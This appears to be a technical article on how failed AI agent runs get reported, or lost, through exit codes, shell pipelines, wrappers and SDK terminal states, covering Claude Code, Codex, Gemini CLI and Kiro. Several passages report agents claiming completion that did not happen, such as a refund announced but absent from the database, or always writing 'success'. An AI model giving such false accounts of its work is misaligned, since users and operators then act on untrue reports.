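# Reporting failed AI agent runs: exit codes, terminal states and typed errors in command-line and API wrappers

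## What a wrapper reports, and the levels at which an agent run can fail

An AI agent is a language model that a program, the *harness*, runs in a loop. The model requests a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which decides what to request next. The loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool or something stops it, such as a limit on time, turns or money that the harness enforces. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from launch to the last recorded event.

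Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, illustrates the loop in its Agent SDK (a software development kit for building agents) with an example in which the agent is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it writes one sentence reporting the fix. Because that turn contains no tool call, the loop ends, and the SDK emits a result message with the same sentence, the cost and a session identifier. With a limit of two turns, the run would have stopped before the edit, and the result message would have had an error label and no final text.

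Harnesses often run with no person watching, launched by a shell script or by a continuous integration (CI) system, which builds and tests software whenever someone changes it. A *wrapper* is any program that launches a harness or calls an agent API and passes a result to its own caller. Wrappers can be nested. For example, a scheduler starts a script, the script calls an SDK, and the SDK starts the harness, which may reach the model through a gateway that fronts several providers. Each layer receives a report from the layer below and passes a report, usually a shorter one, to the layer above.

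### Who reads the status

OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, a guide to running its Codex agent from scripts, lists CI pipelines, pre-merge checks and scheduled jobs as typical uses. In all of these, another program reads the result, and often it reads only the exit code. Zero lets the next step start, while any other value can halt the pipeline, trigger a retry or send an alert.

Benchmark runners read statuses too. They launch many runs, grade them and average the grades, so a run that never properly started can enter the average as a wrong answer. The reader may also be another agent. In Anthropic's SDK, a main agent can hand a subtask to a subagent and gets back only the subagent's final response, so it has to judge the outcome from prose. The person on call looks at a colour on a dashboard and opens the log if it is red.

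A sample workflow in OpenAI's guide acts automatically on these signals. It starts Codex when a CI run ends in failure, and a second job opens a pull request (a proposal to merge a change) if Codex has left a non-empty patch. The prompt tells Codex to rerun the tests, but no separate step runs them before the pull request opens. The pull request asks people to review the changes, which is a reasonable safeguard. However, if the original CI run had wrongly reported success, the repair would never have started.

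### Process status, run status and task outcome

"Failed" can refer to three levels. *Process status* is what the operating system reports about how a process ended. The process either exited with a code between 0 and 255, where 0 by convention means success, or was killed by a signal, a message from the operating system or another process that can stop it. *Run status* is what the harness reports about its loop, for instance that it finished, hit a limit or failed. *Task outcome* is whether the requested work got done, as established by a check that does not rely on the agent's own report.

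| What happened | Process status, as the scheduler sees it | Run status | Task outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hits its turn limit; the launching script catches the error and ends normally | Good: exit code 0 | Bad: hit a limit | Bad: work unfinished |
| An airline agent announces a refund that the database does not contain | Good: exit code 0 | Good: finished | Bad: no refund |
| The agent completes the work; a supervisor kills the process before the final message | Bad: a signal ended it | Bad: no final result | Good: work complete |

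The case in the first row is easy to produce by accident. When a single-shot run in Anthropic's SDK ends in an error, the SDK delivers the result message and then raises an exception. Anthropic's sample script catches the exception so the script exits cleanly when the agent hits a limit. This is convenient in a demonstration, but if somebody copies the script into a scheduled job, the scheduler receives a clean exit even though the underlying harness process returned a non-zero code.

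Run status and task outcome are harder to keep apart, partly because the terms for them overlap. Anthropic's documentation tells programmers to check a field named `subtype` to learn whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. But the loop ends normally whenever the model replies without a tool call, even if the model has wrongly concluded that the tests pass. A normal ending recorded in that field therefore doesn't establish that the work was done. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, separates the two more strictly. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

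The second row comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which uses the term *false success* for a mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the recorded state of its environment. Advani found false success in 3 to 76 percent of failures, depending on the setting. The term is just as useful for wrappers, so here it covers any report of success, by a wrapper or an agent, for a run that failed.

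Putting the claim into a structured field does not make it reliable. AppWorld, one of the two benchmarks in Advani's study, sets agents tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, and agents can write `success` or `fail` to a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs in the published data always wrote `success` on completion. Advani excluded them from the analysis because a value that never varies gives no information about the work.

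### A nightly job that shows green

In an invented example, a scheduler starts a shell script at two in the morning, and the script launches an agent with a thirty-minute time limit. The prompt asks the agent to fix the one failing test in the repository, run the test suite and write a `report.json` file listing the changes. The script pipes the agent's last message into a log so that the team can read in the morning what happened.

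The agent finds a rounding error, edits one file and starts the suite for the last time. The suite is slow, and it is still running when the time limit ends the agent's process. `report.json` does not exist. The agent's last message, from a few minutes earlier, is "The rounding bug is fixed. Running the full suite to confirm." That message goes into the log, the script ends with exit code 0, and the job shows green.

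The edit may well be correct. Nobody knows, because the only run that could have settled it never finished, and the task has failed in any case since it included a report. The failure disappeared at several points:

- the pipe between the agent and the log;
- the time limit, which struck before the harness recorded a final status;
- the script, which had no step that looked for a final status;
- the interrupted test run, whose result never reached the model;
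- the last message, which entered the log as if it were a result;
- the missing `report.json`, for which there was no check;
- the green mark itself, which stands for "passed" and also for "no failure seen".

None of these needs a major bug. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, a set of automatic checks that must pass before software ships, which failed in much the same way without any agent involved. When a data store was not ready, the setup step turned the error into a warning, and the gate marked the affected checks as unavailable. It then counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result. The gate reported a pass even though one group had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. According to Jeon, each layer did what its code specified, and the builds kept passing for about two weeks.

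Jeon calls green "a two-symbol alphabet asked to carry three states". The missing state is "unable to determine". Once the gate had that third value and treated it as a failure, the build turned red on the next run. This is one author's account of an anonymised system, so it doesn't show how common such gates are, but it does show that a series of ordinary, reasonable steps can produce one.

### What travels up: two streams and a result object

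Standard output, or stdout, is the channel to which a command-line program writes its results. Another program can receive that text through a pipe, or the shell can save it to a file.

Standard error, or stderr, is a channel for diagnostics such as warnings and progress messages. A terminal shows it mixed with standard output, but a caller can capture the two separately.

When a run ends, a harness can print a JSON result object, which is a block of text with named fields. It may hold the final message, the cost, a session identifier and how the loop ended. The caller can then look up a field by name instead of searching the agent's prose for signs of a problem.

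Harnesses use the channels differently. According to OpenAI's guide, Codex writes progress to stderr and only the agent's final message to stdout. The guide shows a user piping that message into a file, much as the nightly script does. With a JSON option on, Codex instead writes a stream of events to stdout, including one for a completed turn and another for a failed turn. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an invalid option produces an error on stderr before the run starts. A failure inside the run, such as missing authentication, appears on stdout as the result, according to Anthropic's command-line documentation. The exit code is then non-zero, but a script that ignores it and saves stdout will save the error message as the agent's answer.

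*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a case study of one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, describes one result of such a mix-up. A logging function wrote its diagnostics to stdout, which the calling script captured as data. When requests to a model failed, the lines reporting an HTTP 400 error (the web's code for a malformed request) became part of the next step's input. The next model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it to the user as a routine digest. Wu judged the most important repair to be a single redirection that sent the diagnostics to stderr.

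### Why a false success costs more than a visible failure

When a job is marked as failed, somebody looks at it or a program tries again. Nobody has a reason to do either when it is marked as successful, so a failure reported as a success can take longer to discover. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) offers some evidence of this delay from ordinary CI. The study covers 142,387 jobs in 81 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, and looks at how often developers reran a job without changing the code. They reran about 11 percent of the successful jobs. Reruns of failed jobs typically came within 15 minutes, whereas more than 35 percent of the reruns of successful jobs came after more than 24 hours. Reruns of successful jobs took up 48 percent of the server time used by all reruns.

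A rerun is only a proxy for a silent failure. People may rerun a job that was reported as successful for other reasons, and a false success that nobody suspected leaves no rerun to count. The jobs were also ordinary CI jobs, not specifically agent runs. Aïdasso and colleagues read 92 public issue reports to find the causes of silent failures. In 18 percent of them, the cause was a wrapper that ignored a non-zero exit code.

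Wu's study is the best record of how long agent failures go unnoticed. Its 22 incidents stayed undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and roughly 70 percent were discovered by a person reading the system's output. More than 4,000 unit tests kept passing through most of the incidents. The contrast between human readers and tests is partly an artefact, because a failure caught by the tests would not have entered the collection, and the people who ran the system also classified its failures. In one incident, a weekly review job could no longer call the model, fell back on a filter that output leftover headings, and still wrote a success flag to its status file. The output looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

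Meanwhile, later steps build on the result. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a gateway that gave several simultaneous tool calls the same index number. The receiving program joined their arguments into one malformed string and saved it in the conversation history. Every status code along the way indicated success. The error surfaced only on the next turn, as a parsing failure that sent the developers looking for a network problem. Pandey and Singh argue that loud failures get fixed because monitoring catches them, while silent ones go unnoticed and persist. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

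The same could happen with the nightly job. A release build might start in the morning because the job is reported as successful, and an agent that summarises the night's logs would find a message that the rounding bug is fixed. By the time a customer complained about an invoice, the team would have made several more changes and would suspect those first.

False alarms cause problems too, because they interrupt people and may prompt a retry that repeats an action that had already succeeded, such as paying a refund. But a person who investigates a false alarm can usually resolve it by checking what happened. In Advani's customer-service example, by contrast, the customer believes the refund is on its way and the company's records show a resolved conversation, so neither has a reason to check.

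## Exit codes: how they are set, passed on and lost

In the nightly job, the program that enforced the time limit killed the agent, but the scheduler still received exit code 0. That program, a pipe and a shell script were between the agent and the scheduler, and each of them could replace the exit code.

### From the end of a process to a number

When a process ends, the operating system records an exit code if the process exited by itself, or a signal number if a signal killed it, so the two cases are still distinct at this point. The system keeps the record until the parent process (the one that launched it) collects the record.

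The parent process normally gets only the lowest eight bits of the exit code, which is why codes run from 0 to 255. Larger numbers wrap around, so if a benchmark runner returns its count of failed tasks as its exit code, the parent receives 0 when 256 tasks fail.

A shell then puts both kinds of ending into one variable, `$?`. If the process exited, `$?` holds its exit code. If a signal terminated it, POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires a value above 128, and the Bash manual specifies 128 plus the signal number. SIGTERM, the usual request to stop, is signal 15 and gives 143. SIGKILL, which a process cannot catch, is signal 9 and gives 137. Ctrl+C sends SIGINT, signal 2, which gives 130.

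Bash reserves two more numbers for commands that never ran. It returns 127 if it cannot find the command and 126 if it finds the file but cannot execute it. Scheduled jobs are prone to 127 because a scheduler such as cron searches fewer directories for programs than a developer's terminal does.

Many wrappers are written in Python, whose `subprocess` module follows a different convention. According to its documentation, a return code of -N means signal N killed the process. If the program is missing, Python raises an exception and there is no return code.

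| What happened | `$?` in Bash | Return code in Python |
|---|---|---|
| The process exits with code 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SIGTERM kills the process | 143 | -15 |
| The process catches SIGTERM, cleans up and exits with 143 | 143 | 143 |
| SIGKILL kills the process | 137 | -9 |
| The file exists but cannot run | 126 | none (exception) |
| The command does not exist | 127 | none (exception) |

The third row applies to Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation says that when a non-interactive run receives SIGTERM, Claude Code stops any running shell command, runs its session-end hooks (user-defined scripts) and exits with code 143. A Python wrapper that detects killed runs by looking for negative exit codes would therefore probably miss this one.

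Python wrappers can also change or lose the exit code when they pass it on. If SIGTERM kills the agent and the wrapper ends with `sys.exit(proc.returncode)`, the wrapper exits with -15. The system keeps only the low eight bits, so the caller sees 241, which matches no convention. If the wrapper doesn't wait for the agent to finish, the return code is still `None`, and `sys.exit(None)` exits with 0. Probably the most common way to lose the code is not to check it. `subprocess.run` doesn't raise an exception for a non-zero code unless the programmer passes `check=True`, so a wrapper that doesn't check the code continues and exits normally.

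### Four ways to lose the code in a shell script

In the following script, `agent` stands for any agent's command-line interface (CLI).

```bash
# 1. A pipeline returns the code of its last command
agent "fix the test" | tee run.log
echo $?                      # the code from tee, usually 0

# 2. The fallback always succeeds
agent "fix the test" || true

# 3. The declaration has an exit code of its own
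export answer=$(agent "fix the test")

# 4. Another command runs before the script reads the code
agent "fix the test"
echo "Agent finished"
code=$?                      # the code from echo
```

`tee` copies its input to a file and to the screen, and it succeeds as long as it can write. The nightly job lost its failure here. The option `set -o pipefail` makes Bash return the last non-zero code in the pipeline, if there is one. That repairs the first example, but it's a blunt tool. OpenAI suggests piping test output through Codex to get a summary of the failures. In shortened form:

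```bash
npm test 2>&1 | codex exec "explain these failures" | tee summary.md
```

When test output is piped through Codex to `tee`, the pipeline normally returns the exit code of `tee`, which hides a Codex failure. With `pipefail`, the pipeline fails whenever the tests fail, even if Codex does its job of summarising the failures. The script should therefore check Codex's own exit code, which Bash keeps in `${PIPESTATUS[1]}` until the next command overwrites the array. `pipefail` can also report a failure when the reader of a pipe, such as `head`, simply stops early. The writer may then be killed by SIGPIPE (signal 13), and the pipeline returns 141.

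People write `|| true` because `set -e` stops the script at the first error and they don't want a failed agent run to end it. Writing `code=0` and then `agent "fix the test" || code=$?` also keeps the script running, and it saves the exit code.

The third way to lose an exit code is harder to see. `export`, `local` and `declare` are themselves commands, so `local answer=$(agent ...)` succeeds even if the agent fails. A plain assignment, `answer=$(agent ...)`, returns the agent's code. Claude Code prints failures inside a run on standard output, so if a login fails in the `local` version, the script gets a code of 0 and an error message in `answer`.

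These mistakes also occur in published examples. A Codex guide hosted on Mintlify, a documentation platform, has a sample workflow for GitHub Actions (GitHub's CI service). One step has Codex run the tests and fix failures, and pipes its output to `tee`. The next step is supposed to print that Codex failed if `$?` isn't 0, but it can never do so. GitHub Actions starts a new shell for each step, so `$?` is 0 when the checking step begins. It also leaves `pipefail` off by default, so the Codex step passes even when Codex fails. If the Codex step did fail, GitHub Actions would skip the checking step.

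Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Exit Codes and Error Handling*, makes a subtler mistake in a retry loop. The loop is supposed to retry runtime errors and stop at once on code 2, which Vaughan gives as Codex's code for wrong arguments. In outline:

```bash
if codex exec "Review src/ for critical issues"; then
    break
fi
EXIT_CODE=$?
if [ "$EXIT_CODE" -eq 2 ]; then exit 2; fi
```

When the condition of an `if` is false and there is no `else`, the whole `if` statement returns 0. `EXIT_CODE` is therefore always 0, and the test for 2 never succeeds. A misspelt option would be tried three times, with pauses between attempts, and then reported as code 1. Reading `$?` on the first line of an `else` branch would fix this. Much of the advice in Vaughan's article on handling exit codes carefully is sound, and the shell makes this mistake easy to make.

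### What the agent CLIs document

Assuming that the number reaches the caller intact, it has to mean something. The agent CLIs differ widely in how much they distinguish.

Google documents the exit codes for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, on two pages. The *Headless mode reference*, which covers running without a terminal interface, lists 0, 1, 42 and 53. The *Troubleshooting guide* lists 41, 42, 44, 52 and 53, and marks only 42 and 53 as specific to non-interactive runs. A script written from the headless page alone would have no branch for code 41, which indicates an authentication failure.

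*Exit codes* lists four codes for the CLI of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. One is recent, as the February 2026 version of the page listed only 0, 1 and 3. Because codes can be added, scripts need a branch for unknown numbers, and the sample script in both versions has one.

Codex has no official table of exit codes. Neither OpenAI's guide to non-interactive mode nor its Chinese edition, *非交互模式*, includes one. OpenAI's *Command line options* describes the options of `codex exec`, the non-interactive command, without giving exit codes for them, although it does say that `codex login status` exits with 0 when the user is logged in. The guide documents an error exit for only one failure, which occurs when a tool server that the user has marked as required does not start.

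| CLI | Documented exit codes |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (`claude -p`) | 0 success; non-zero for a failed run; 143 after SIGTERM |
| Gemini CLI | 0 success; 1 general error or API failure; 41 authentication; 42 invalid input; 44 sandbox; 52 configuration; 53 turn limit |
| Kiro CLI | 0 success; 1 general failure; 3 required tool server did not start; 4 requested agent not available |
| Codex, according to Vaughan | 0 success; 1 runtime error; 2 wrong arguments |
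| Codex, according to the Mintlify guide | 0 success; 1 general error; 2 authentication; 3 configuration; 4 model or API error; 130 interrupted by the user |

The last two rows contradict each other, since a bad API key gives exit code 1 in Vaughan's article and 2 in the Mintlify guide. Vaughan's version has better support. The article names a Codex release (0.139), shows the command with a false key alongside the resulting message and code, and draws on a community collection of 81 tests, while the Mintlify guide gives only a table. Both are secondary sources, so a team that wants to distinguish between non-zero codes should trigger the errors in the release it uses. Two quick runs, one with a misspelt option and one with a false key, would settle the disagreement over code 2.

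None of the tables has a code for work that the agent finished but got wrong. Vaughan states explicitly that a Codex run that writes buggy code still exits with 0. Codex can also run tests, accurately report that they failed and exit with 0, so the Mintlify guide blurs the difference between failed tests and a failed run when it recommends printing "Tests failed" if `codex exec "run tests"` returns non-zero.

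A run can also exit with 0 after starting without some of its tools. Agents often get tools from separate programs, called servers, that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. When an MCP server fails to start, Kiro by default logs a warning and leaves the exit code unchanged. With the option `--require-mcp-startup`, Kiro exits with code 3 instead. In the newest version of Kiro's engine, the option also covers a server that reports no status within 30 seconds. If a user passes Claude Code a list of MCP servers that contains an invalid entry, Claude Code skips the entry, continues and exits cleanly. Anthropic notes that a warning appears on standard error when a developer runs the command by hand, but when a CI runner captures standard error, Claude Code prints no warning and records the skipped server only in a field of its event stream.

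A specific code doesn't always show how far the run got, either. Kiro can exit with code 4 because the requested agent is missing, but it may detect this only after the first turn has begun. By then its default agent may have called tools. A caller that treats code 4 as a startup failure and retries could repeat that work.

### What wrappers do to the number

A wrapper may handle a specific exit code but return a less specific one. Kiro's sample script prints different messages for codes 3 and 4, then exits with 1 in both cases. A person can distinguish the two by reading the log, but the program that called the script receives the same code for both.

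gstack, a collection of skills (packaged instructions and scripts) for coding agents, includes a skill with which one agent can call Codex. The wrapper in this skill originally tested the exit code only for 124, the number that the `timeout` utility returns when a time limit expires. Every other non-zero code took the same path as success. When Codex rejected the wrapper's arguments, it exited with an error and produced no answer, while the explanation went to a temporary file. The calling agent got nothing back and could only guess why. According to a comment in the repaired code, which refers to issue 1327 in the project's tracker, an agent could read "no output" as a silent stall of the model or the API. It might then wait or try again, when the real problem was a wrong option.

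The repaired wrapper prints any other non-zero code with the first line of the error output. It has to take the code from `PIPESTATUS` because it pipes Codex's events into a formatting program. It also tries `pipestatus`, the similar array in zsh, which is numbered from 1. This is one project's account of its own bug, and it does not reliably show how often the bug misled anyone. However, other wrapper authors could easily make the same mistake by testing for the code of one failure they expect and letting every other code through.

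clinvoker, whose command is `clinvk`, runs other agent CLIs as backends and has the opposite problem. It passes on too much. According to clinvk's *Exit Codes*, the wrapper returns 1 for its own general errors and 6 when its time limit expires. For a single prompt, it also passes on any backend code from 2 upwards unchanged. If a backend exits with 6 for a reason of its own, the caller sees a timeout, and the sample script on the same page prints "timeout".

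None of the CLIs in the table above documents a 6, so the collision is more a risk than a known failure. But CLI Agent Spec's *Exit Codes & Status Signaling*, a guide to building command-line tools that agents can use, recommends 6 for a conflict, such as a resource that already exists, and 7 for a timeout. If clinvk ran a backend that followed this scheme, a caller would mistake a conflict for a timeout and would probably retry, which is the wrong response to a conflict.

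Passing codes through also means the caller must know which backend ran to interpret them. If a wrapper put Kiro and Codex behind one command, a 4 from Kiro would mean a missing agent, while, if the Mintlify guide is right, a 4 from Codex would mean a model or API error. clinvk avoids this in its commands that run several prompts together, which return 0 if everything succeeded and 1 if anything failed, including a timeout in one part. These codes are unambiguous but give the caller very little information about a failure.

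GNU `timeout`, an older Unix wrapper, passes on the exit code of the command it runs, but returns 124 if the time limit expires and 125 if `timeout` itself fails. The command could also return those numbers, but few programs use them. An agent wrapper that reserves 6 for itself is much more likely to clash with another tool's exit code, because most tools use low numbers first.

### Should an unfinished task exit non-zero?

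Developers disagree about whether the exit code should indicate failure when an agent runs out of turns. In that case, the harness worked, the model answered every request, and the run stopped at a limit somebody chose.

Gemini CLI exits with 53 when a run reaches its turn limit. nanoPyCodeAgent, another coding agent, exits with 0 in the same situation so that benchmark runners do not retry the run. A runner that treats a non-zero code as a machine failure will restart the task, giving the agent a second attempt at a problem it failed to solve within its budget. The retry costs money and can inflate the score. With a 0, the runner grades whatever the agent left behind, which is the right treatment for an agent that ran out of turns.

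The drawback is that 0 now covers both finished and unfinished runs. This is acceptable in a benchmark because a grader checks the work afterwards, but a nightly job with no grader would report success for an agent that stopped halfway through an edit.

Gemini CLI's choice also has drawbacks. A CI system that retries every non-zero code will repeat the whole run, pay for it again and may repeat side effects such as posting a comment. A script under `set -e` will stop before it can save the partial work. A caller can avoid these problems by handling 53 separately, but no caller can tell the two cases apart once both return 0. *codex-wrapper 0.1.2*, a Rust library for running Codex, has a function that lets the caller list which non-zero codes to accept. For those codes, the function returns the output and the original code instead of raising an error, but still marks the result as unsuccessful.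 A benchmark runner could accept 53 in this way and grade the run without repeating it. A separate non-zero code therefore seems the better default for a general-purpose CLI.

A run can also return a non-zero code after completing its work. Bob (2026), in *When Exit Codes Lie*, describes an autonomous Codex session that chose a task from a queue, committed two fixes, pushed them to the shared repository and then exited with 126. The monitoring system recorded a failure. Bob calls this "an accounting bug" and argues that exit codes suit programs that do the work themselves, while an agent's harness can break during cleanup, after the work is done.

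The complaint is partly fair. By shell convention, 126 suggests that a command could not run, and the session had plainly run. But the two pushed commits show only that the agent did something, and it may not have done what the task required. A wrapper that changes the code to 0 because it finds commits treats activity as evidence of success and hides whatever went wrong at the end. Storing the original code beside the corrected one would at least let someone investigate the cleanup.

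Vaughan's workflow for reviewing pull requests also turns a failure into exit code 0. If Codex fails at runtime, the step prints a warning, sets a variable to show that no valid review exists and exits successfully, so that an unreliable API does not hold up everybody's work. Only a serious finding in a completed review blocks the merge. A team may prefer this, but an API outage then lets every change through unreviewed under a green mark. The release gate in Jeon's study similarly counted violations only among the checks that had run. In Vaughan's workflow, the variable still records that the review is missing, but this helps only if somebody reads it.

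Tools other than agents have long used different exit codes for a negative answer and a failed run. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match and a higher number when an error occurs. GitHub's *About exit codes* says that CodeQL, its program for analysing source code, returns 1 when a command successfully determines that the answer is "no" and 2 when something goes wrong. CodeQL also has codes for more specific cases, including 32 if it found no code to analyse, 33 if one or more queries timed out while the others may have produced results as usual, and 98 if someone cancelled the evaluation.

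An agent CLI could use the same distinction to separate "the work is not done" from "the run broke". It would need to choose the code for "not done" carefully, because Gemini CLI and Kiro already use 1 for general errors, and an uncaught exception in a Python program also exits with 1. If 1 also meant "not done", a caller could mistake a crash for that result. GitHub warns of a similar problem in CodeQL, where the underlying Java virtual machine can, in severe cases, exit with its own non-zero code. Only a few CodeQL commands use 1 for "no", perhaps for that reason or because most callers expect 1 to mean an error.

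The caller also has to interpret the exit code correctly. CLI Agent Spec points out that an agent running `grep` may mistake exit code 1, which means no match was found, for an error and retry or give up, although the search worked. Similarly, any script that only tests for zero would treat a new code for unfinished work as an error.

A wrapper can check the agent's work by running a separate command whose exit code depends on the result. In an earlier version of OpenAI's CI example, the workflow ran `npm test --silent` in its own step after `codex exec` ended, and opened a pull request only if both steps succeeded.

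## Terminal states in agent APIs and SDKs

An exit code is available only after the process ends, but agent APIs and SDKs also report a run's status while it is in progress, so the caller must determine whether each status is final.

### States that end a run and states that only wait

It helps to treat a run as a state machine. The run is always in one state from a fixed list, and only certain transitions between states are possible.

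```
queued ---> working ---> completed, failed or cancelled
             |   ^
             v   |
        input required
```

Completed, failed and cancelled are *terminal* states, which a run never leaves. A queued run is waiting for capacity. A run that requires input has paused for an answer, an approval or a login, and continues when it gets one.

Several interfaces name such states. In OpenAI's Responses API, through which programs call OpenAI's models, a response can be `queued`, `in_progress`, `completed`, `incomplete`, `failed` or `cancelled`. The November 2025 version of MCP added tasks as an experimental feature, which lets a client start a slow request and collect the result later. An MCP task can be `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`. Version 0.3 of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for handing work from one agent to another, has nine states, including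 `submitted` for a task that has not started, `auth-required` for one that needs a login, `rejected` for one that the agent declined, and `unknown`.

A wrapper often learns the state by polling, which means asking again every few seconds. The following loop looks reasonable:

```python
run = start_run(task)
while run.status == "in_progress":
    time.sleep(5)
    run = get_run(run.id)
return "error" if run.status == "failed" else "ok"
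```

If the service is busy, the new run comes back as `queued`. The loop then never starts, and the function returns "ok" before the model has processed the prompt. It also returns "ok" for `cancelled` and `incomplete`. The loop should continue until the run reaches a status that the programmer has listed as terminal. It also needs a branch for runs that require input, because nobody is there to answer during a nightly job. In that branch, the wrapper should report what input the run is waiting for.

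A waiting run can also look finished. In the Claude Agent SDK, a hook that runs before a tool call can defer the call so an application can show it to a person and resume the session later. The SDK then emits a result message with the stop reason `tool_deferred` and the details of the pending call. Anthropic's type definitions include the field for the pending call only on successful results. A wrapper that checks only for success will therefore report the run as finished while the agent waits for permission.

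A caller sometimes stops reading while the run continues. The Python SDK raises an error when a single message is longer than 1,048,576 characters, which can happen when the agent reads a PDF of about 393 KB. If the application holds a client open, the client receives nothing more after this error. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps running and can still make changes, so the application has to disconnect before it starts again. If a wrapper reports a failure and retries without disconnecting, two agents may edit the same files.

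The first result message isn't always the last. When an application sends several messages into one session, each turn emits its own result, and background tasks add more. If several background tasks finish together, Claude Code may answer them all in one turn, and all but the last then produce an empty result with a turn count of zero. A result can include the number of messages from people that are still waiting, but Anthropic warns that another turn can follow even when this number is zero, because it excludes notifications from background tasks.

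### The result message in the Claude Agent SDK

The result message has a `subtype` field with five documented values.

| `subtype` | How the loop ended | Final text in `result` |
|---|---|---|
| `success` | Usually, the model replied without requesting a tool | yes |
| `error_max_turns` | The run reached its turn limit | no |
| `error_max_budget_usd` | Spending reached the cap | no |
| `error_max_structured_output_retries` | The agent produced no valid output in the requested format | no |
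| `error_during_execution` | Another error stopped the run, or the session crashed | no |

Anthropic tells programmers to check the subtype before reading the final text, because that text exists only on success. A wrapper that skips the check has no answer to pass on after an error. If it falls back on the agent's last message, it may pass on a progress note as the answer, as the nightly job did.

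Every subtype includes the session identifier, the number of turns and the cost, so a caller can resume a run that reached a limit. Claude Code checks spending against the cap only after a model response arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the price of that response, plus whatever running subagents spend before they stop. In a session with several messages, the turn count can restart for a message that was still queued when a turn hit the limit, while the spending total keeps growing.

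The result also has a *stop reason*, which comes from the model API and describes why the model stopped generating. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven, including `end_turn` for a normal ending and `refusal` for when the model declined. `max_tokens` means that the response reached its token limit, and `model_context_window_exceeded` means that it reached the limit of the model's context window. `stop_sequence` means that the model generated text at which the caller had asked it to stop.

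The other two, `tool_use` and `pause_turn`, don't end a run. With `tool_use`, the caller has to execute a tool and return the result. With `pause_turn`, a tool loop on Anthropic's servers has reached its iteration limit, and the caller has to send the content back for the model to continue. The SDK normally handles tool calls itself, but a wrapper that calls the model API directly must treat a run that returns either value as waiting for the caller.

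On an error result, the stop reason describes the last model response before the failure. According to a comment in Anthropic's sample code, a run stopped by its turn limit may have a stop reason of `end_turn` or `tool_use`. A wrapper that reads only the stop reason can therefore misclassify an unfinished run as one that ended normally.

If the session crashes, Claude Code writes a substitute result before exiting, with the subtype `error_during_execution`, a null stop reason and cost fields that may be zero. If they are zero, a dashboard that adds up costs from these results will leave out the cost of the crashed run.

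`error_during_execution` covers so many cases that a caller can seldom tell from it alone whether to retry. A newer field, `terminal_reason`, is more specific and has 19 values, including `prompt_too_long`, `api_error`, `aborted_tools` and `hook_stopped`. A result may also contain the HTTP status of the API error that ended the conversation. Retrying could help if the provider was overloaded, but won't if the prompt was too long.

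### Success without an answer

Programs that use an agent's answer often ask for *structured output*, which is data in a format the caller defines with a JSON schema. Claude Code adds a tool named `StructuredOutput` to the session, which the agent calls to return its answer. If the data doesn't match the schema, the agent gets an error and tries again. A valid answer appears in the `structured_output` field of the result.

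A run can end with the subtype `success` and no `structured_output`. Anthropic says to check whether the model refused the request or the schema is impossible to satisfy, for example because it requires a string whose minimum length is greater than its maximum. A wrapper that checks only for `error_max_structured_output_retries`, the result a programmer might expect from an impossible schema, would miss these runs.

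That subtype can also mislead in the other direction. When Claude Code switches to a fallback model mid-response, it can withdraw a completed answer. If no later attempt replaces that answer, the run ends with `error_max_structured_output_retries` even though no validation failed. A developer who relies on the name would start debugging a schema that works. The `errors` list on the result shows whether validation failed or the answer was withdrawn.

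Anthropic's rule for structured output is to treat a result as a failure if `is_error` is true or `structured_output` is missing, whatever the subtype. The Boolean field `is_error` can be true even when the subtype is `success`, for example when the last model request ended in an API error or a refusal.

A refusal can count as success at this level because it is a reply without a tool call, which ends the loop normally. The user still has no answer, and repeating the same request will probably produce another refusal. If the application has configured a fallback model, the SDK retries the turn on that model and emits an event naming both models. The run can then end with a useful answer from a model other than the one chosen for the task, and the switch appears only in the event stream.

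The hardest case to catch occurs when a hook blocks a prompt before the model sees it. According to Anthropic's reference, the application still gets a success result, with `is_error` set to false and the hook's block message as the `result` text. The turn count is 0 and `terminal_reason` is missing, but only the text identifies the hook as the cause. A wrapper that checks both `subtype` and `is_error` would still save the block message as the agent's answer. A caller that requires structured output would probably detect the problem, because the structured output field should also be missing. Other callers can treat a success with zero turns as a run in which no work happened, unless they sent a command such as `/compact`, which Claude Code completes without entering the agent loop.

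### One mapping across the interfaces

Codex reports less. Its JSON event stream has three events for the status of a turn, `turn.started`, `turn.completed` and `turn.failed`. In OpenAI's sample stream, `turn.completed` contains token counts but not the reason the turn ended. The guide also lists an `error` event without defining it, so a program reading the stream should log that event and keep reading until `turn.completed` or `turn.failed` arrives or the stream ends.

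The table below compares Codex and the Claude Agent SDK with the three interfaces that have explicit states. A dash means the interface has no separate value for the case.

| What happened | Claude Agent SDK | Codex events | Responses API | MCP tasks | A2A tasks | What "ok" or "error" hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run has not started | no result yet | no turn event yet | `queued` | `working` | `submitted` | The run is not over |
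| The run is in progress | no result yet | `turn.started` | `in_progress` | `working` | `working` | The run is not over |
| The run waits for the caller | `success` with stop reason `tool_deferred` | – | `completed` with a function call in the output | `input_required` | `input-required`, `auth-required` | Somebody has to act |
| The agent finished | `success` | `turn.completed` | `completed` | `completed` | `completed` | Nobody may have checked the work |
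| The model or agent declined | `success` with stop reason `refusal` | – | `completed` with a refusal in the output | – | `rejected` | A plain retry is unlikely to help |
| The run reached a limit | `error_max_turns`, `error_max_budget_usd` | – | `incomplete` | – | – | The caller may be able to continue the work |
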